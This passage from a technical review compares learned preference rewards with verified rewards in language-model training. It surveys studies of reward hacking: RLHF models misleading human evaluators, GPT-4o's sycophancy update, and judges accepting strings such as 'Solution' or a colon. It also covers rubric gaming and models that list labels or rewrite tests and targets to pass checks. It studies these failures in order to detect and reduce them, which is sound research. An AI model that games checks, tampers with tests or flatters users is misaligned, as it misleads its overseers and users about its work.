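where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

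The part with K reproduces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues measured. The part with M comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model the data contain no information about any others, so a policy can at most choose the best relevant response among those 2M. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Once K passes about log(pM), further optimization brings no improvement.

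To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root comes only from the larger proxies. Returns to data diminish steeply under either version. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 600 to 360,000, multiplies √log M by only 1.41.

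If this holds for real preference training, it counts against learned rewards, because the bound applies however well developers fit the reward model. But the theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others. A real reward model generalizes from responses it has seen to similar ones, which the theory represents only crudely through p. The experiments also used best-of-n and a related reweighting of samples instead of reinforcement learning, and they included no human labels.

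Developers can delay overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain responses pessimistically, reduced it. Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into k such rounds adds β × d × log k to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up. So a learned reward need not fail at a fixed point if developers pay for the labels and retraining, the expense DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

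### Wrong answers that persuade people

If training can exploit a model of human judgement, it may also produce responses that fool humans themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could see the passage. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter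 coding model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Setting | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
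| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. After training, the question-answering models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on testing them instead of reading them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

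Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was a standard RLHF setup. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage. The policy received only its opening, cut so short that 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it, by GPT-4o's estimate. Under those conditions, both the policy and the reward model can rely on little besides how plausible an argument sounds. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information by design because this reflects realistic human evaluation.

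They reran the version with the general reward model, this time using the full passages and Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. In the programming setting, however, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the prompts. A limit of 384 tokens on each program may also have encouraged dense code.

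Given the critique, the question-answering results show what optimization does when the judge can't tell whether an answer is true, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The rerun also counts against the broader case for verifiers, because with adequate information, training on a learned preference model made the policy much more accurate.

### The GPT-4o update

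OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

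The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. When training and evaluation both reward what users like in the moment, a model that pleases users too much will do well at both.

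The episode is limited evidence against learned rewards in general. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment without figures, and it lists changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors. Ratings that users give mid-conversation also differ from paid labelers' comparisons. A verifier was not an alternative here, because no program can check whether a reply to an upset user is good for that user.

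### What a program changes

The evidence supports the claim that learned rewards degrade under optimization, but the claims about verifiers need separate support. One is that verifiers have no learned part to exploit. This is true of a program that compares integers, but becomes less true as answers grow more complex. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. The sample included only disagreements, so this figure isn't the checker's overall error rate. Still, the researchers found rules fragile enough for such answers that they used a 120-billion-parameter language model as the verifier in training. Such a verifier is itself a learned judge, though it has a reference answer to compare against.

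Efficiency is also a weaker argument for verified rewards than it seems, because a reward model scores a response in a single pass, which takes little compute compared with generating thousands of tokens of reasoning. Verified rewards save more by removing the need to collect comparisons and retrain the reward model. If training on verified rewards can run longer, the main reason is that the reward stays accurate. An inaccurate reward would be no reason to continue, however easy it was to compute. DeepSeek trained far longer on verified rewards than on preference rewards, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it, because the preference rewards covered different tasks, such as writing.

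Wen and colleagues ran a fairer test, which trained on the same problems with different rewards. Their programming results in the table didn't involve a reward model, because they had too few human judgements to fit one. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, to imitate how their evaluators checked code. This reward was a verifier in every sense used so far, because a program ran the code and returned 1 or 0. Its output had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. Training against it still produced the programs that misled people.

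Rewarding only programs that passed all of a problem's tests improved correctness, and evaluators' approval of wrong programs rose much less than under the other reward. Both rewards were fixed programs with no learned components, but they differed in how much of the task they checked.

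## The case for learned judgement where no program can check

For most requests, no program can check much of what matters. Suppose a user wants help turning down a friend's wedding invitation. A program can count the words in the reply and confirm that it mentions the right date, but it can't check whether the reply is kind or sounds like the user. Clear writing, good advice, tact and sound judgement have no answer key, so training only on checkable results doesn't directly reward them.

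### What an answer key leaves out

Even when a question has a right answer, some correct replies can be better than others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe a user who asked for the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The user preferred the second reply. An answer matcher could reward the right name, but it would give the same reward with or without the advice.

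People often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, so comparisons let them supervise tasks that they can judge but would struggle to demonstrate. Developers could instead train the model to imitate good replies written by people, but this is expensive, and there is no single correct reply to imitate when the goal is politeness or creativity.

People also disagree about what makes a response good. The South African example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A standard reward model gives each response one score for everyone, which can favour the majority's taste. Verifiers don't solve this problem because they don't score taste.

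Preference training uses noisy comparisons to estimate a quality that nobody observes directly. More comparisons average out the noise, but not the biases that labelers share. RLVR has a much cleaner signal, but successes may be rare. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight responses contains a correct one only 0.8% of the time, so the policy needs about 125 groups on average to get one it can learn from. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore regard the two methods as complementary, with RLVR suited to tasks that have an external check and preference training still necessary for subjective ones.

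### Rewarding reasoning with a preference model

RLVR made long chains of thought common in mathematics and code. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested whether a preference reward could make these chains useful for everyday requests too. Their policy writes a chain of thought and then a response, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores only the response.

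They started from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To teach the format, they fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had prompted to write out its reasoning. They then ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real users, with eight responses per prompt. They also trained a baseline for each model with the same prompts, reward model and algorithm but no reasoning. The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks.

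| Starting model | No reasoning, before RL | No reasoning, after RL | Reasoning, before RL | Reasoning, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 7.1 | 32.1 | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base | 12.0 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama instruct | 18.5 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen instruct | 17.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 | 39.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference reward, which raised the average by 15 to 25 points without any reasoning. Models that reasoned averaged another 3 to 8 points higher. But on a creative writing benchmark, the model trained from base Llama scored lower with reasoning (80.9) than without it (84.2).

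Language models scored the answers on these chat benchmarks, so Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a blind human comparison on 50 prompts. The reasoning version of the base Llama model beat its baseline 62% of the time. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the human evidence is only suggestive.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the reasoning. The base Llama model reached a chat average of 35.4 with the original reward model, 14.8 with a weaker one and 39.0 with a stronger one. But with the stronger reward model, it scored 47.7 on a general knowledge test, compared with 61.7 with the original.

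In another experiment, the researchers started from the fine-tuned base Llama model with reasoning and ran 120 updates on chat prompts with the preference reward, on mathematics problems with verified answers, or on alternating batches of each.

| Training | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | WildBench (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
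| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Training on mathematics alone did not improve chat, and training on chat alone barely improved mathematics. Training on both kept most of the gains in mathematics and on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. Each subject received half as many updates in the mixed training, which may explain some of the loss. These results are direct evidence that, for a small model, the two rewards improve different skills and can be combined.

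Preference training also made some checkable behaviour worse. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a short program can easily check, such as "do not use commas", the instruction-tuned Llama model with reasoning fell from 72.3% to 57.1% during reinforcement learning. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, because preference models have difficulty detecting whether a response followed such an instruction.

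Reasoning didn't protect against reward hacking either. When the researchers added a bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely", 96% of the reasoning model's responses contained it after 70 updates, compared with 19% of the baseline's. The baseline had caught up by 100 updates.

### Judges with and without a reference answer

A language model can also grade responses directly. Such a judge reads the prompt and the response, usually writes out some reasoning, and returns a score. If it also receives a reference answer, it only has to check whether the response matches that answer. Otherwise, it has to assess whether the response is correct or good.

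For tasks with no correct answer, developers often have the judge compare responses in pairs. Aggarwal and colleagues present each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a position, and average the scores. Comparing all pairs in a group of eight responses this way takes 56 judgements, while comparing one randomly chosen response with each of the others takes 14.

A judge with 32 billion parameters learned to grade a policy with 1.7 billion. The policy generated 16 responses to each problem, a larger model labelled them correct or incorrect, and the judge received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. The judge was therefore trained through RLVR, with another model's judgements as the reference answers.

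The policy then trained on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based checker can't reliably compare. Before this training, it averaged 35.2% on five mathematics competitions. Training with the rule-based checker raised the average only to 35.7%, and the best of three conventional reward models raised it to 36.1%. The trained judge raised it to 43.2% with reference answers and 43.4% without them. On problems with easily checked answers, the gap was much smaller, with 39.6% for the checker and 40.9% for the judge with reference answers.

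So a judge can outperform a program even in mathematics, if the program handles the answers badly. But this judge was almost 20 times the size of the policy, and part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. When the untrained policy model served as its own judge, the average rose to 38.8%, and training that small judge didn't help.

A judge can be accurate on a fixed set of answers and still fail in training. One small verifier model agreed with human labels in 83% of the difficult cases that Aggarwal and colleagues collected. When they used it to train a policy on problems with complex answers, the policy's average score across several benchmarks fell from 13.3 to 9.5. Training on the same data with a stronger judge raised the score to 31.8.

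### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a written list of criteria, usually specific to the prompt. The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the decisions. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights:

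reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative weights avoided) / total size of all weights

Suppose a user wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The response explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (+5).
- It advises the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist (+3).
- It recommends a dose without knowing the user's medical history (−2).

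An empty response would earn 0.2 for not recommending a dose. A response that also gives the explanation, but no advice, earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. One that gives both the explanation and the advice but recommends a dose earns (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. GRPO would favour this last response over the one without advice, so if recommending a dose is the more serious fault, the weights are wrong. People can at least see this error and change the weights, which they can't do with the single number from a conventional reward model.

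### How policies exploit a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with such rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. To check whether the responses deserved their rewards, the researchers had a reference panel score the same responses with the same rubrics. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three stronger models from different companies that were not used in training.

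Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria the judge had started to credit since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. If the judge newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected four, the error rate would be 40%.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
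| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

These rates show that under the weak judge, a growing share of the policy's new credits was false. They cover only new credits, so most of the policy's total reward may still have been deserved. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but both judges made the same kinds, giving credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic.

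The researchers also looked for a way to detect the problem without the expensive panel. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were when the policy saw only the question. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training, though each setting had only one training run.

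### When the rubric is at fault

Even a better judge can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. For the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it wasn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

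Most of the rubric weight, 90.2%, rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the policy's responses grew much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The imbalance is a plausible cause, though the researchers didn't test this by changing the weights. Their rubrics may also be unusually lopsided, since checks for false claims or unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

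### Judges that accept a colon

Language models can also make mistakes that no human grader would. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these as correct, even though it had the reference answer.

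They then tried ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them less than 1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the flaw in their own judges by adding 20,000 negative training examples to 160,000 ordinary ones. Each negative example was the opening sentence of a solution, labelled as incorrect. The retrained judges almost never accepted the ten strings, which had not appeared in the added examples.

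A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy finds it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the policy writes a string by how often the judge accepts it. For example, if a string makes up 2% of the 256 responses in each step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it is rewarded about three times per step. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first string to take over had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that string in only six of them.

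Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of eight responses, a meaningless string gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only +0.58 if it is one of six accepted.

The policy in these experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such strings by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them through fine-tuning. The three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The newest judge they tested, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14 strings, so this particular flaw looks fixable. However, 300 steps is a short run, and the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw happened without any planting.

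### A boundary of degree

Verified and learned rewards lie on a spectrum. An answer matcher for integers has no learned part, and its standard is fixed before training starts. When a language model compares the response with a reference, the standard is still fixed, but a neural network applies it. With a rubric, the standard is a list of written criteria, many of which need interpretation. A judge without a reference applies its own standard, and so does a conventional reward model, which learned its standard from human comparisons.

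A reward's reliability depends on how much of the task it covers and how often it is wrong about the responses that training makes common, not on how much of it is learned. The trained judge outperformed a rule-based checker on complicated mathematical answers, while Wen and colleagues' two-test verifier rewarded misleading programs.

Developers can also split a single reward into parts and score each part differently. For a request to explain a country's inflation rate in under 100 words, a program can count the words, a reference can supply the correct figure, and a learned judge can assess whether the explanation is clear. Scoring more parts with programs removes some of the judge's errors, as long as each program measures what the developers care about.

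## How verifiers are gamed, and whether training makes it worse

RLVR rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so any mistake in the verifier becomes part of the training target. Researchers agree that verifiers make mistakes, but disagree about how those mistakes affect the trained model. Some argue that RLVR can work despite a noisy verifier, and that a trained model's shortcuts come from its base model. Others argue that training turns rare shortcuts into dominant ones.

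### Two kinds of error

False negatives in mathematics often come from notation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a verifier that only compares text and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because the reference answer is written as (6 − e²)/(6e²).

False positives are the usual problem with test suites, which may accept a program that is correct only for the tested inputs, like the Fibonacci function described earlier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) collected 16 wrong programs and four correct ones for four short coding tasks. A deliberately weak verifier, which ran only the visible tests and also gave credit for printing the expected text, accepted all 16 wrong programs. A stricter verifier with hidden tests rejected all of these and accepted the four correct programs.

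*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. When rule-based checkers accept an answer in mathematics, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. The rejection rate depends heavily on how developers configure the checker. Four configurations of widely used software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of them mathematically identical to the reference. Checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

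Test suites can still have gaps after expert review. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs that programmers screened by hand for clear descriptions and fair tests. Rajan (2026) sampled tasks from it and had an automated attacker look for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the attacker found such a patch for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% after repeated attempts. It also succeeded on at least 25% of the tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments. These figures measure how many tasks a determined attacker can game, and a policy that isn't searching for gaps may exploit them less often.

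Formal proofs have a similar weakness, because the statement being proved may be trivial or mistranslated. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 defects, 398 of them confirmed by machine proof.

### One update with shortcuts in the group

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a programming task. One solves it, three are shortcuts that pass the tests without solving it, and four fail. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each passing response an advantage of +1 and each failing response −1. The three shortcuts have a combined advantage of +3, compared with +1 for the correct solution.

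If the update multiplied the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, the ratio of shortcuts to honest solutions would stay at three to one. Once the failures had disappeared, the policy would solve the task honestly 25% of the time, up from 12.5%, and take a shortcut the other 75%. The average reward would be 100%, four times the actual accuracy.

Real updates needn't preserve the ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows this for a simple policy with separate parameters for each prompt. The logarithm of the ratio between two accepted responses' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the policy's failure rate times the difference between those probabilities, so the response that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. If the three shortcuts were all the same response, the ratio would rise above three to one.

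The dispute is therefore about both where a shortcut comes from and whether its share of the accepted responses grows during training. These questions are separate because a shortcut can originate in the base model and still become far more common under RLVR.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied tasks in which a model has to infer a general rule from examples. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and writes a rule in formal logic to explain the labels. The rule might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The usual verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it produces the right labels.

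A model can pass this check without finding any rule by listing the correct label for each train ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" and so on). Some outputs made the list look like a rule by classifying a train as eastbound if it had any of several individually named cars.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car, kept their colours and other properties, and checked the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the second. The table covers 1,000 tasks, including 250 in the hardest tier.

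| Model | Trained with RLVR | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes, for longer | 2% | 13 |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 |
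| GPT-4.5 | presumed not | 2% | 0 |

None of the models classed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. OLMo-3, which was trained with RLVR, also produced none at either of the two sizes tested, so RLVR didn't always lead to shortcuts. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of them used RLVR. The models also differ in size and in how long they reason. Shortcuts were concentrated on tasks the models couldn't solve legitimately. GPT-5 nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks and on none of the 250 easiest.

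The OLMo models provide a closer comparison because their training is public. OLMo-3.1 had the same setup as OLMo-3 32B with more RLVR, and only the longer-trained model produced shortcuts. In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and the other with the check on renamed trains. With the usual verifier, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the usual score kept climbing while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

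That is direct evidence that the choice of verifier can cause the behaviour, but it comes from one run per verifier on one kind of task.

### Training with the true reward in view

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where software can compute the true reward for every response, which most studies cannot do. An access-control program decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy has to explain the decision by citing the features behind it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, software can find every smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

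The exact reward is mainly the F1 score of the cited features, which is 2PR / (P + R). Precision P is the share of cited features that matter to the decision, and recall R is the share of a complete reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites only those three gets an F1 score of 1. One that cites those three and five others has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is about 0.55.

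Arunkumar and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against weakened versions of this reward, while also scoring every response with the exact version. One weakened version checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so the explanation with eight features received the same reward as the one with three.

After 150 steps of training on the weakened reward, the policy averaged 0.940 on that reward across 96 held-out cases, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight features on average. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. Training on a second weakened reward, based on recall alone, produced the same padding, with a final score of 0.974 on that reward and a true score of 0.692.

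When only the correct decision was rewarded, nearly every response stated it, so in 137 of the 150 steps all responses in a group earned the same reward and the policy learned nothing. The true score ended at 0.714, slightly below where it started. The policy hadn't learned a shortcut, but the reward gave it no signal for improving its explanations.

The harm from the sufficiency check varied in size but recurred in all ten replication runs, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. These rewards score explanations, so the numbers don't transfer to ordinary answer matchers, but they show how far a reward can diverge from the truth within 150 steps.

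### Why random errors do less damage

A verifier's errors are random if they don't depend on anything in the response except whether it is correct. Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. A wrong response then earns a on average and a right one earns 1 − b. The difference between them, which Gupta and Joshi call J, is

J = 1 − a − b

A verifier that accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, the difference between the two rates. Correct responses still earn more on average, so training favours them, but the signal is weaker than with a perfect verifier. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong responses.

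Plesner and colleagues tested this on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, for each group, they inverted all the results with probability p. Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 60% of it at 20% corruption.

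When whole groups of responses were corrupted, the model's score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result at every tested rate up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Corrupting individual responses did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best validation score was 86.4%, compared with 90.0% for clean training.

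Some models tolerate less reward noise than others. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards, while Qwen2.5-7B still learned well at 40%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on benchmarks even with random rewards, so their tolerance of noise may be weak evidence about other models.

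All these experiments draw the errors anew each time, whereas real verifiers repeat the same errors. For example, a test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it on every later attempt. Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments don't model such persistent errors.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied arithmetic tasks in which the verifier made systematic errors, meaning errors that depend on a property of the response. Training without these errors reached a pass@1 of 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6%. When it wrongly rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

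Overall error rates didn't predict these outcomes. If the policy rarely uses a verifier's trigger at first, the verifier will have a low error rate at the start of training, but each rewarded use makes the trigger more common. Random errors have no pattern that the policy could learn to repeat.

### Evidence that shortcuts are inherited

The best evidence for inheritance comes from a study of flaws in a real test suite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two sets of models on the same 250 MBPP problems with the same settings. One set earned rewards from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a separate suite of about 105 tests per problem that a later project had generated automatically. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the success criteria before collecting the data.

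The main model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps with five random seeds per suite. During training, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger suite. On held-out problems, the models trained on the larger suite scored 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The weak tests inflated the reward without measurably reducing ability, though the experiment couldn't reliably detect a true difference below about 1.5 points.

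The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite also stayed almost flat, going from 14.5% to 15.2%. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failing programs and judged 48% to be wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or in the checking itself, such as tests that rejected correct code.

Zhang then sampled programs from the untrained models on 11 problems where particular errors kept earning rewards. On nine of the 11, among incorrect programs that passed the original tests, the untrained models made the same errors at least as often as the trained ones. This means training had selected mistakes the models already made. Runs of 800 steps on two other model families also showed no increase in shortcuts, although a moderate increase in one of them could have gone unnoticed.

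Small models wrote these wrong programs for short problems, and the programs showed no sign of deliberate cheating, such as tampering with the tests. The result is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts that work on many tasks at once.

### Evidence that training amplifies them

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an easier way to cheat. The task is to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with the problem and one with the test, and can edit both. It earns the reward if the test passes, so it can also earn it by changing the target or by making the test always return "true". A separate program, which isn't used in training, checks whether the model solved the original problem.

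Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its responses, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six models got better at the actual task.

For these six, the researchers added supervised fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%, and their accuracy on the original problems collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

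The amount of cheating in the fine-tuning data also mattered. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after the original fine-tuning, but reached about 80% when cheating solutions made up at least 5% of a smaller dataset. The fine-tuning data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, a method found in o4-mini's solutions, instead of changing the target. This behavior carried over to other coding benchmarks.

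The model inherited the shortcut from a small part of its fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning then amplified it until it became the usual response.

### When the share of shortcuts grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises while correctness falls. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p × (1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% during training, and q starts at 20%, so that 40% of responses are correct at first. If q stays at 20%, correctness rises to 48%. If q rises to 40%, correctness falls to 36% even though the reward went up. If q rises to one third, correctness stays at 40%.

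Under idealized training with exact gradients and no false negatives, they show that q grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

G, H and N stand for correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each s is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the probability of its group fastest.

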